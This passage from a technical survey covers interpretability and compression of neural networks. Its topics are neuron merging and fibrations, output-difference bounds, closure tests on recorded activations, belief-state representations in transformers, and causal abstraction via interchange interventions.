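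$$\rho(v)\sum_{u\in G}\frac{W(u,v)}{\rho(u)}=\rho(v')\sum_{u\in G}\frac{W(u,v')}{\rho(u)}\quad\text{for every group }G\text{ in the layer below.}$$

The published definition omits the division by $\rho(u)$, which makes it wrong for networks with several hidden layers. In Prabhakar's example, suppose the two lower neurons always have values $x$ and $2x$. The upper neurons' incoming weights still have equal totals, 1 + 3 and 2 + 2, but the neurons receive $7x$ and $6x$, so merging them would change the output. With the division included, the theorem that merging leaves the outputs unchanged is correct.

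Finding the groups is fast in principle. Each layer depends only on the one below, so an algorithm can process the layers in order without going back. Ressi and colleagues state that this takes time proportional to the number of connections in the network. The pseudocode in the journal version, *Compressing neural networks via formal methods* (Ressi, Romanello and colleagues, 2024), is slower because it compares neurons in pairs, so its running time can grow with the square of a layer's width.

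### Experiments with planted redundancy

Neurons whose weights are a combination of several others' weights generally can't be removed without changing what the network computes, because ReLU does not preserve sums. Suppose two neurons have inputs of 3 and −1 before ReLU. A third neuron whose weights and bias are the sums of theirs has an input of 2 and therefore a value of 2, but the first two neurons have values of 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The third neuron is redundant only when the inputs to the first two don't have opposite signs.

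Ressi and colleagues tested how much this matters with a small image classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They created redundancy artificially in a layer of 128 neurons by keeping the weights of some neurons and overwriting the rest with combinations of the kept weights. They then froze this layer and retrained the rest of the network to recover its accuracy. They could remove the overwritten neurons without losing accuracy when the kept weights all had the same sign. When the signs were mixed, accuracy fell as they removed neurons, and it fell faster when each removed neuron depended on three or four others instead of two.

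The 2024 experiments used the same approach on three networks: an image classifier, an autoencoder (which compresses an image and then reconstructs it) and a network that predicts whether a house costs more than the median. Ressi and colleagues repeated each test 20 times. In the autoencoder, they could remove 112 of the 128 neurons in the chosen layer, which cut the whole network's parameters by 44%, from 205,856 to 116,144. Removing the neurons did not affect performance if all the layer's weights were positive and the combinations were exact.

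They also added random errors to the planted combinations. With positive weights, the autoencoder still performed acceptably with errors of up to 5% of the average weight, and the house price network lost little accuracy even at 20%. In the image classifier, removing a neuron did less damage if that neuron depended on many others, even with errors of 15%. With mixed signs, performance worsened quickly in all three networks.

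The good results come from an artificially easy case. The layer below has ReLU neurons, whose values are never negative, so a neuron with positive weights and no negative bias never switches off. The layer is then purely linear, and Ressi and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks the non-linearity a network needs to learn. Realistic networks have weights of both signs. The 44% reduction also measures how much redundancy the researchers planted, so it doesn't indicate how much an ordinary trained network has.

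### How much redundancy trained networks have

More recent work has applied approximate merging to ordinary trained networks. In *M-Fibration Theory with Applications to Weighted Graphs*, Boldi, Velarde and Makse (2026) treat a network as a graph with a weight on each connection. They use fibrations, which are maps from a graph to a smaller one that preserve what each node receives. When the weights are ordinary numbers, this again gives the condition on incoming totals. Their theory also allows connections to carry anything that can be added, such as grids of weights, so it can be used to merge whole channels in convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small grids of weights across them.

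In the approximate version, neurons can share a group if their incoming totals all lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a common centre. Boldi and colleagues measure this distance relative to the median distance between neurons in the same layer. The merged neuron's incoming weights are the centre, and its outgoing weights are the sum of the group's outgoing weights. They applied this method to three trained networks without retraining. Two classify MNIST digits, and the third, VGG16, sorts small colour photographs into ten classes.

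| Network | Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Units kept | Parameters kept | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0 | 400 (100%) | 100% | 97.76% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.4 | 305 (76%) | 79% | 97.53% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.5 | 169 (42%) | 45% | 79.6% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0 | 176 (100%) | 100% | 99.09% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.4 | 166 (94%) | 93% | 98.89% |
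| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.5 | 18 (10%) | 2.6% | 14.7% |
| VGG16, photographs | 0 | 5,248 (100%) | 100% | 94.16% |
| VGG16, photographs | 0.30 | 3,610 (69%) | 55% | 91.53% |
| VGG16, photographs | 0.35 | 3,233 (62%) | 44% | 90.18% |
| VGG16, photographs | 0.40 | 2,493 (48%) | 28% | 10.0% |

With no tolerance, all three networks keep every unit, so it appears that none of them contains a pair that could merge without error. Some units are approximately redundant. Merging can remove about a quarter of the fully connected network's units while lowering accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and 31% of VGG16's units while lowering accuracy by 2.6 points. With a slightly larger tolerance, VGG16's accuracy drops from 90% to 10%, which is no better than guessing.

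Boldi and colleagues attribute the sudden collapse to their merging rule, which uses the full tolerance for every neuron. They report that methods that merge only tight clusters lose accuracy more gradually but do not guarantee that every neuron is within $\varepsilon$ of its group's centre. The size of the tolerance probably matters too. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, two neurons in the same group can be 0.8 times the median distance apart, so many merged neurons may not be near-copies. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, they could be as far apart as a typical pair of neurons in their layer.

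The guarantee also concerns only the weights and does not limit how much the outputs change. The evidence that the outputs change little is accuracy on test images. The main advantage of a condition on weights is that it covers every input, and approximate merging therefore loses this advantage unless a separate bound limits the change in outputs.

*TropNNC* (Fotopoulos, Maragos and Misiakos, 2026) provides a bound of this kind. Its method groups similar ReLU neurons using only the weights. In its basic form, it gives each merged neuron the average of the group's incoming weights and the sum of the group's outgoing weights. The outgoing weights are summed because two identical neurons together contribute twice as much as one, so averaging these weights would halve the neurons' combined effect.

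For a network with one hidden layer and one output, they describe each neuron by a vector, its incoming weights and bias multiplied by the size of its outgoing weight. They group these vectors separately for positive and negative outgoing weights, and replace each group by its sum. If an input vector has length at most $r$, the output then changes by at most

$$\sqrt{r^2+1}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(s_i,\delta_{\max}),$$

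where $s_i$ is the length of neuron $i$'s vector and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance from any neuron's vector to the average of its group. With 100 neurons, $r=10$ and $\delta_{\max}=0.001$, the output changes by at most about 1 on any input of that size.

For deeper networks, Fotopoulos and colleagues prove an error bound that multiplies the sizes of the layers' weight matrices, so it can become very large. They consider the worst case unlikely, because a single input would have to cause the largest possible error in every layer, and all these errors would have to align. They also extend the method to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, which adds an error of up to about 0.17 per neuron, multiplied by the neuron's outgoing weight. They tested the method on image classifiers, including ones trained on the large ImageNet dataset, and found it competitive with ThiNet, an established method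 that uses training data.

Their analysis also shows why one cannot ignore ReLU and look for redundancy in the product of two successive weight matrices. Two neurons with opposite incoming weights and equal outgoing weights cancel out in that product, but in the network they compute $\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$, which is the absolute value of $x$.

Weights seem to be a better guide than activations for choosing which neurons to merge. Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026), in *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, trained ten networks on MNIST, with 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer. They grouped neurons either by their weights or by their activations on 10,000 training images. They built each merged neuron either by averaging weights or by fitting new weights to reproduce the group's average activation. Grouping neurons by weights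 and fitting the merged neurons to activations worked best. Under heavy compression, grouping by activations did worse. Tests on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

Kuniya and Ohkubo suggest that activations only partly show what a neuron does. Two neurons may respond alike to the recorded inputs but differently to others. Random inputs worked well for fitting the merged neurons but badly for choosing which neurons to merge.

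### Bounding the difference between two networks

Another approach is to calculate the largest possible difference between the outputs of a network and a smaller replacement, however the replacement was obtained. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, join the two networks into one that runs both side by side on the same input. If one has fewer layers, they add layers that pass its values along unchanged until both have the same number. A final layer subtracts one output from the other. They then use reachability analysis, which calculates a region containing every output the joined network can produce from a given set of inputs. The largest value in that region bounds the difference between the two networks for all those inputs.

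They call this difference the approximate bisimulation error, but it compares only outputs, unlike Prabhakar's condition. The method therefore tests behavioural faithfulness, and it is a much stronger test than running examples because it covers a whole set of inputs.

Xiang and Shao applied it to ACAS Xu, a system of networks that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and Xiang and Shao trained replacements with two hidden layers of 10. To check a safety property, they enlarged the set of unsafe outputs by the bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs. If the small network's outputs avoid the enlarged set, the original network must be safe. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

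The method proved 18 of 27 networks safe and left nine undecided. Three of the nine were unsafe. The other six were safe, but the bounds on the difference between the original network and its replacement were too large to show it. These six had bounds from 0.0369 to 0.1838, while the 18 proved safe had bounds of 0.0254 or less. The method is therefore useful only when the replacement is close to the original. In a separate test on a randomly generated network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons, the bound was 26.1.

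Checking the small networks first saved roughly a fifth of the checking time. Checking all 27 originals took about 2,240 seconds, while the small networks took about a second or less each. But nine networks remained undecided and still needed the full check, which took about 1,790 seconds. The reported times also appear to exclude calculating the bound, which requires analysing a joined network that contains the original, so the actual saving may be smaller.

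The same construction could test closure, with each half of the joined network computing one of the two routes around the commuting square. If the coarse maps are linear and the account's step uses ReLU, the joined network is an ordinary ReLU network, and reachability analysis would give an upper limit on the closure defect for every activation state in a chosen region. There appears to be no published attempt to do this on a language model, and the computation could take too long to be practical. The slowest of the ACAS Xu checks took more than eight minutes for a network with only 300 hidden neurons, while a single layer of a large language model has many thousands.

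## Recorded activations: whether the present macrostate predicts the next

Researchers can also test closure by running a trained network on many inputs and recording its activations. They then measure how well the present macrostate predicts the next one, and whether anything else in the network improves the prediction. This is practical even for networks too large for reachability analysis, but the results hold only for inputs like those tested.

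### A held-out test of closure

A flexible coarse map can fit accidents in the data, so the final check needs inputs that played no part in fitting it. A full test has four steps:

1. Divide the inputs into a fitting set and a test set. Each text should go entirely into one set, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context.
2. Fit the coarse map on the fitting set, then leave it unchanged.
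3. On the fitting set, train several predictors of the next macrostate. One receives only the present macrostate, another also receives earlier macrostates, and another receives the present macrostate and the activation state.
4. Compare the predictors' average log loss on the test set. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the macrostate that actually came next.

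If also giving the predictor earlier macrostates or the activation state reduces the loss, the present macrostate omits something relevant, and closure fails on those inputs. If the loss doesn't fall, closure may still fail, because the predictors may be too weak to use the missing information.

The activation state matters more here than the history, because an account can pass the history test without being closed. This happens with the four-state chain whose blocks resemble fair coin tosses.

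The comparison can also show which part of an account is wrong. If a flexible predictor given only the macrostate predicts the next macrostate better than the account's own rule $g$, researchers can improve the rule without changing the coarse map. If adding the activation state improves the prediction further, the coarse map has discarded information that helps predict the next macrostate.

The activations at all token positions determine the next layer's macrostate, so researchers can calculate it by running the layer. Any uncertainty that remains given the present macrostate is therefore a failure of closure. For a step to the next token, much of the uncertainty comes from the text, so every predictor should receive the token that actually came next, just as probabilistic bisimulation treats each input separately.

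### Markovian Circuit Tracing

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* carries out part of this test on small transformers. The training data came from hidden Markov models, which are Markov chains whose hidden states produce visible tokens at random. Each hidden Markov model had four hidden states and six tokens. The transition probabilities between hidden states were always the same, but the tokens revealed more about the hidden state in some versions than in others. In the easy version, three of the four states each produced their most likely token with a probability of 0.72 to 0.78. These probabilities were between 0.35 and 0.65 in the medium version and about 0.22 to 0.25 in the hard one.

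For each version, X trained five two-layer transformers from different random seeds, for a total of 15. All came within about 0.02 nats per token of the best possible prediction loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits). X then generated 800 new sequences of 40 tokens and used 60% of them to sort the activation states into four clusters by distance. He matched each cluster to a hidden state, fixed the clusters, and counted the movements between them on a separate 20% of the sequences.

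The table gives the main results, averaged over the five seeds. Transition error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true transition probabilities and those of the clusters, where 0 is perfect. The gains are reductions in log loss when predicting the next cluster. The last two rows show how much the network's output changed when X replaced an activation state with one from another sequence.

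| Measure (in nats) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition error, trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Transition error, untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Transition error, shuffled labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Gain from knowing the present cluster | 0.104 | 0.0323 | 0.00035 |
| Further gain from knowing the previous cluster | 0.0106 | 0.0049 | none |
| Output change, swap within a cluster | 0.0087 | 0.0073 | 0.0010 |
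| Output change, swap between clusters | 0.236 | 0.0795 | 0.0030 |

Compared with shuffled labels, which show the result expected by chance, the trained networks do well in the easy version and moderately well in the medium one. Untrained networks, which have the same architecture but random weights, are a stricter baseline. In the easy version they do almost as well as the trained networks, likely because their activations still depend on the latest token, which usually reveals the hidden state. Clusters that only group activations by token would then have much the same transitions as the hidden states.

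Training had an effect only in the medium version, where the trained networks had a lower error than their untrained counterparts for all five seeds, by 0.049 on average. In the hard version, neither trained nor untrained networks did better than chance. A second set of transition probabilities gave the same pattern, with errors of 0.158, 0.324 and 0.466 as the tokens became less informative.

X also replaced activation states with the average of a cluster and measured the divergence between the output and the token probabilities of the matching hidden state. In the easy version, using the correct cluster's average reduced the divergence from 0.785 to 0.323, while using a wrong cluster's average raised it to 0.938. In the hard version, the divergence was nearly the same with the correct average (0.0223) and a wrong one (0.0228).

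### What the clusters show about lumpability

A low transition error shows only that the clusters resemble the process that generated the text. Like any table of movement rates, it is not evidence of closure. A closed account of the network could have more states than that process and quite different transition probabilities.

The history gains are more relevant. Closure requires that the previous cluster add nothing to the prediction of the next one once the present cluster is known. In the easy and medium versions, knowing the present cluster improves the prediction, which shows only that the clusters are informative. Adding the previous cluster improves it further, by about 10% of the first gain in the easy version and 15% in the medium one, so both versions violate closure by a small but measurable amount. In the hard version the previous cluster adds nothing, but only because the clusters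 contain almost no information about what comes next.

X did not test whether the activation state improves the prediction of the next cluster, which is the most important part of the closure test. Its swaps instead test whether the clusters preserve what matters for the next token. They mostly do in the easy version, where a swap within a cluster changes the output only about 4% as much as a swap between clusters. But X appears to have recorded the activations after the last layer, where a change at one position cannot affect later positions. If so, these swaps cannot change the next cluster when the text is held fixed.

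There is also a reason to expect four clusters to fail. A network that sees only tokens cannot know the hidden state for certain. The best possible predictor keeps a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Let $\eta$ be the present belief written as a row of probabilities, and let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix of joint probabilities that a hidden state produces token $x$ and moves to each other hidden state. After token $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

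$$\eta'=\frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The new belief depends only on the old belief and the token, so belief states satisfy closure separately for each token.

Merging beliefs usually destroys this property. Suppose we sort beliefs in the easy version into four macrostates by their most likely hidden state. After a long run of the token that state 1 produces most often, the belief about the state that will produce the next token is close to (0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0). If the next token is the sixth, which is rare in states 1 to 3, the belief becomes about (0.39, 0.30, 0.26, 0.05). Both beliefs are in the same macrostate, because state 1 is the most likely in each. But the probability of still being in this macrostate one token later is 0.72 from the first belief and 0.39 from the second. Even a perfect predictor would therefore fail a closure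 test with these macrostates. The clusters in X's experiment may have somewhat different boundaries, but they must also merge a wide range of beliefs.

### Belief states in trained networks

Belief states are a better candidate for closed macrostates, and there is evidence that networks represent them. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on a hidden Markov model with three states, whose possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. They used linear regression to predict the belief from the network's 64-dimensional activations. The predictions reproduced the fractal, including on the 80% of the data held out from fitting. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point.

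Belief states contain more than next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues give the example of a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. A predictor that starts without knowing its place in the cycle should give 0 and 1 equal odds after seeing either 01 or 10. After 01, the next token is the random bit and the one after that must be 0. After 10, if the next token is 0, the one after that must be 1, but if the next token is 1, the random bit follows. A coarse map that kept only next-token probabilities would merge these two situations and lose closure.

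Shai and colleagues tested whether a trained network keeps such distinctions, using a process with 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token probabilities explained 31%. The full representation appeared only when they combined the activations from all the layers, so a closure test confined to one layer could have missed it.

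Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a one-layer transformer builds them. The attention part of the layer does not calculate each belief from the previous one. It approximates the belief by starting from the long-run probabilities $\pi$ of the hidden states and adding a separate correction for every token $z_s$ so far:

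$$\pi+\sum_{s}\big[\Pr(\text{hidden state now}\mid z_s)-\pi\big].$$

Older tokens count for less, and in one of the networks their weight fell by a factor of about 0.55 per position. This sum has a different geometry from the true beliefs, and the rest of the layer then converts it into a close match to them.

This limits what a token-to-token closure test can show. The sequence of beliefs could pass perfectly even if the network never uses one belief to compute the next, in which case it would be wrong to describe the network as updating its beliefs step by step. Passing would show only that the macrostate contains enough information to predict its successor. A layer-to-layer test would be more informative about how the network computes its beliefs.

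Being able to read beliefs from activations is also weak evidence of learning. In the easy version of X's experiment, a linear predictor recovered the beliefs with an average divergence of 0.029 when using trained activations, 0.032 when using untrained activations, and 0.027 when using only the last four tokens. In the medium and hard versions, the last four tokens worked much better than the trained activations. But Shai and colleagues' networks came to represent beliefs more accurately during training, so the value of this evidence depends on the process.

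Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five independent processes. Representing beliefs about all the combinations of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs about each process take only 10. The activations came to occupy about 10 dimensions. When the processes were not fully independent, the networks still began by learning separate beliefs, even though this made them less accurate. A short list of continuous variables may therefore describe such a network better than a few clusters, with a closure defect wherever the processes interact.

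Clusters can be misleading in other architectures too. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes recurrent networks, which carry a state from one step to the next. These networks imitate discrete hidden states through continuous movement. Their activation states linger in slow regions and move between them after passing through small "kick-zones". The activation state's distance from a kick-zone would probably help predict the next cluster. If so, the clusters are not closed.

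In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six openly available language models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. They filled the prompt with 20,000 tokens from a hidden Markov model that the language model had probably never seen, and repeated this for 40 such processes. Linear regression on the activations at the best layer explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in beliefs, depending on the language model and the process. For two of the four families of processes, the activations contained clearly more information about beliefs than the next-token probabilities could account for. Editing the activations to represent a different belief also shifted the next-token predictions towards those the new belief implied.

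This is the closest work on large language models to a test of belief states as macrostates, but it does not test closure. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the information beyond the next-token probabilities affects predictions at later positions. They also warn that the models may represent some other feature from which one can calculate the beliefs. Even activations on sequences with only short-range patterns often predicted the beliefs surprisingly well. A closure test would have to fit the map on some sequences and then, without refitting it, check on other sequences whether the decoded belief and the next token predict the next decoded belief as well as the full activation state does.

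### A layer-by-layer test on a trained transformer

The most direct published test of one-step closure on a trained transformer comes from Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They propose four conditions for a valid account, each of which may fail on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The condition they call component equivalence is an approximate version of the commuting square:

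$$\Pr\big[\pi_i(f_i(x))=g_i(\pi_{i-1}(x))\big]\ge1-\varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the activation state before step $i$, and $\pi_{i-1}$ and $\pi_i$ are the coarse maps before and after it. Prefix equivalence makes the same comparison after the account has run by itself from the input, so it includes errors from earlier steps. The other two conditions convert the account's macrostates back into activation states, insert them into the network, and check whether the final answer changes.

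Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT, a logic problem. Each input is a formula with ten clauses and up to five true-or-false variables. A clause such as "$x_0$ or not $x_1$" is satisfied when at least one of its two parts is true, and the network has to decide whether some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

Palumbo and colleagues describe the network in three steps. The first layer gathers the two parts of each clause, so the macrostate is a list of ten clauses. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 neurons respond to particular assignments that satisfy the formula, and the macrostate records which of the 34 have an activation above 0.5. Finally, the network outputs yes if any of them is active. The researchers tried two sets of rules for the 34 neurons. Under the simple rules, a neuron is active if any of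 a few assignments satisfies the formula. The more complex rules are small decision trees, in which an assignment can also switch a neuron off.

The table shows the share of formulas on which the account was wrong. The figures are upper limits of 95% confidence intervals.

| Macrostate predicted | Rules for the neurons | Wrong after one step | Wrong when run from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of clauses | either | 0.004% | 0.004% |
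| Active neurons | decision trees | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Active neurons | simple | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Final answer | decision trees | 0.43% | 1.28% |
| Final answer | simple | 0.43% | 0.29% |

The list of clauses was correct on every test formula, ignoring the order of the two parts within each clause. The account is much less accurate about the neurons, partly because a prediction counts as wrong if it misses even one of the 34. If errors were independent across neurons, a failure rate of 18.2% would correspond to an error rate of only about 0.6% per neuron.

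The simple rules are worse than the decision trees at predicting the neurons but better at predicting the final answer. The network is right on 99.76% of formulas, so any correct 2-SAT program would disagree with it on only about 0.24% of them, whatever steps the program used. An error of 0.29% in the final answer is therefore no evidence that the account has the right steps. The test of the middle step does provide evidence about the steps, and the decision trees do better on it.

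The errors in the middle step probably come from the account's rules, not the coarse map. The list of clauses contains almost everything about the input except the order within each clause, and Palumbo and colleagues found that this order has little effect on the second layer. With better rules, the list should therefore be nearly enough to predict the neurons. Palumbo and colleagues limited each decision tree to four endpoints to keep it readable, although they found that larger trees were not much more accurate. A flexible predictor given only the list of clauses could show how much of the error better rules would remove.

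The cut-off of 0.5 also discards information that the network uses, because the macrostate treats weak and strong activations alike. When Palumbo and colleagues inserted the account's predictions into the network, they had to set each active neuron to 2 to preserve the answer. When they used 0.5 instead, the answer changed on up to 24.9% of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5% with the simple rules. One neuron with an activation of 0.5 is often too weak to produce a yes, but several together can be enough.

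### How the errors combined

Palumbo and colleagues prove that if each step fails on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the account fails on at most a share $i\varepsilon$ of them after $i$ steps. This is the same kind of bound as the simple one for a Markov chain. When they deliberately damaged the account by replacing each clause with a random one 1% of the time, the list of clauses was wrong on about 9.5% of formulas.

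With the decision trees, the one-step failure rates were 9.4%, 18.2% and 0.4%, which add up to 28%, but the account's final answer was wrong on only 3.2% of formulas. Many errors disappeared because the last step depends only on whether any neuron is active, so a mistake about one neuron often makes no difference. At the middle step, however, earlier errors raised the failure rate from 18.2% to 21.2%. The one-step test could not detect this increase, so it is worth measuring accumulated error as well as one-step error.

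### When the definition of a match decides the result

The test requires macrostates that either match or don't, so it is hard to apply when an account uses continuous quantities. Palumbo and colleagues had this problem with a well-known network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. According to the existing account, the network converts the numbers into sines and cosines, combines these using trigonometric identities, and picks the answer with the largest total.

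When Palumbo and colleagues rounded the combined sines and cosines to one decimal place, the account failed on every input. They then counted two macrostates as equal if both had the same effect on the rest of the account and the rest of the network, and the account passed on every input. But this definition comes close to the trivial solution, which labels each activation state with the answer it will produce. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the network computes the sines and cosines accurately. They acknowledge that ignoring differences without later effects limits how well the test can check internal steps. A measure of distance between macrostates would avoid having to either require equality to one decimal place or ignore every difference that leaves the answer unchanged.

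## Interventions: what causal abstraction tests and what it has found

Recorded activations can show that a macrostate predicts what comes next, but not that the network uses it. Causal abstraction tests this with interventions.

### Causal models and constructive abstraction

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that calculates its value from those of other variables. An intervention replaces one or more of these rules with fixed values. For example, if $X$ is a digit and $Y$ records whether $X$ is greater than 5, setting $X$ to 8 makes $Y$ true, but setting $Y$ to true has no effect on $X$. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and set these variables perfectly, which is impossible with the weather or an economy.

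A coarse account can also be a causal model, in which case its macrostate is the list of its variables' values. To compare it with a network, one assigns each variable of the account its own group of neurons and leaves out any neurons the account ignores. Each group needs a function that translates its neurons' values into a value of the variable. The account is a constructive abstraction of the network if

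$$\tau(\text{network under }i)=\text{account under }\omega(i)$$

for every intervention $i$ that sets whole groups of neurons. Here $\tau$ translates all the groups at once, and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the account.

Geiger and colleagues prove that every such translation combines three operations: ignoring variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable. They illustrate this with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. It has three neurons,

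$$y_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad y_2=\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad y_3=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),$$

and its output is half their sum. They ignore $y_3$, merge $y_1$ and $y_2$ into one variable, and reduce that variable to a yes or no answer to whether $x_1$ is the larger number. The account outputs $x_1$ if the answer is yes and $x_2$ if it is no.

This account gives the right output for every input, but it fails under intervention. For the input (3, 1), the neurons equal 2, 0 and 4, and the output is 3. For (2, 7), the first two neurons equal 0 and 5. If we copy those two values into the network while it processes (3, 1), the output becomes half of 0 + 5 + 4, or 4.5. The corresponding intervention in the account changes yes to no, so the predicted output is 1. The network uses the size of the difference between the two input numbers, which the yes-or-no variable discards. Geiger and colleagues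 present every step of this simplification as a constructive abstraction, but the last step is not one if interventions on the merged variable are allowed.

### Interchange interventions

The intervention above is called an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a base input but replaces part of its activation state with the values that a source input produces. The researcher then makes the matching replacement in the account and compares the two outputs.

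The Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, using three hidden neurons, $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$. The proposed account first computes $S=x+y$ and then adds $z$, and the researcher suspects that $L_3$ holds $S$. The base input is (1, 3, 5) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the account, $S$ is 4 for the base and 9 for the source, so replacing 4 with 9 in the base computation changes the output from 9 to 9 + 5 = 14. If copying the value of $L_3$ from the source run into the base run also makes the network output 14, this is evidence that $L_3$ plays the role of $S$.

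Two possible designs for the network show what the test can detect. In both, the output is $L_1+L_3$ and $L_2$ has no effect. Design 1 has $L_3=x+y$ and $L_1=z$, as the account requires. Design 2 has $L_3=x$ and $L_1=y+z$. Both always give the correct sum, so we can't distinguish them by their outputs on ordinary inputs. The table shows every swap of $L_3$ between three inputs.

| Base | Source | Account | Design 1 | Design 2 |
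|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 5) | (4, 5, 6) | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| (1, 3, 5) | (2, 3, 1) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| (4, 5, 6) | (1, 3, 5) | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 6) | (2, 3, 1) | 11 | 11 | 13 |
| (2, 3, 1) | (1, 3, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (2, 3, 1) | (4, 5, 6) | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the account correctly predicts the network's output. It is 100% for design 1 and 33% for design 2.

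Design 2 gets two predictions right only because the base and the source have the same second number in those cases, so it doesn't matter whether $L_3$ includes that number. The score therefore depends on the choice of inputs. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are random digits, design 2 scores about 10%, but it scores 100% if every input has the same second number. Swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so adding the three possible self-swaps to the table would raise design 2's score to 56%.

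The number of possible swaps grows quickly. Geiger and colleagues use a task called hierarchical equality, in which the input is two pairs of objects and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. In the natural account of this task, the first step is to check whether each pair matches, and the second is to compare the two results. With only three kinds of object, there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and source for an intervention on one pair check and 531,441 if both checks receive values from separate sources. Geiger and colleagues ran all of these on a network they had designed by hand to implement this account, and it passed every one. Researchers can test only a sample of the possible swaps in a language model.

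Researchers who control the training can also train a network to pass the test. The Stanford AI Lab describes interchange intervention training, which performs swaps during training and rewards the network for giving the output that the account predicts. For the adding network, this would favour design 1 over design 2.

### Variables spread over many neurons

Swapping whole neurons works only if the network keeps the account's variables in separate neurons. A small example from Geiger and colleagues shows what can go wrong. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs in a coordinate system rotated by 20 degrees:

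$$y_1=0.94x_1+0.34x_2,\qquad y_2=-0.34x_1+0.94x_2.$$

The output is 1 if $1.28y_1+0.60y_2=2$, which is true only when both inputs are 1.

Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's $x_1$ with the source's changes the account's output from 0 to 1. But copying the first neuron from the source gives the values 1.28 and 0.94. The sum in the output rule is then 2.20, so the network still outputs 0. Each neuron depends on both inputs, so copying one neuron doesn't replace $x_1$ alone. If we instead rotate both activation states back by 20 degrees, copy the first coordinate from the source and then restore the rotation, the neurons become 1.28 and 0.60 and the network outputs 1.

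Distributed alignment search looks for a suitable rotation when nobody knows it in advance. The researcher first chooses a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable of the account gets. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both activation states.
2. Copy the coordinates assigned to the variable from the source to the base.
3. Rotate the result back and run the remaining layers.
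4. Adjust the rotation so that the network becomes more likely to give the output the account predicts.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Because the search chooses the rotation to make the account succeed, only the score on new swaps counts as evidence. A rotation can mix neurons but cannot do much computation, which is an important safeguard.

### Measuring an approximate fit

The definition also has versions that allow errors. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, start with a distance between states of the account. For each input and intervention, they measure how far the state the account predicts is from the state obtained by running the detailed model and translating the result. The account is an $\alpha$-approximate abstraction if this distance is never greater than $\alpha$.

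They also give less strict versions for inputs with known probabilities. One averages the error over inputs but still takes the worst intervention. Another is the probability that the error reaches some serious level $\beta$. The table gives these measures for design 2 of the adding network, with random digits as inputs and the error measured at the output. For each swap, the error is the difference between the second numbers of the base and the source.

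| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest error on any swap | 9 |
| Average error for the worst source | 4.5 |
| Chance of an error of 5 or more for the worst source | 50% |
| Average error over all swaps | 3.3 |
| IIA | 10% |

Judging an account by its worst intervention can be too strict, because there may be many ways to carry out an intervention that the account treats as one. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F. In principle, one could superheat one corner and freeze the rest, but a heater with a fan would not do that. They therefore allow averaging over the likely ways of carrying out each intervention. The adding network has the same ambiguity. Setting $S$ to 9 while the base is (1, 3, 5) should give 14. In design 2, it gives 12 if the source begins with 4 and 5, but 8 if it begins with 0 and 9. Averaging is risky for a safety claim, since an attacker may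 look for the unlikely cases.

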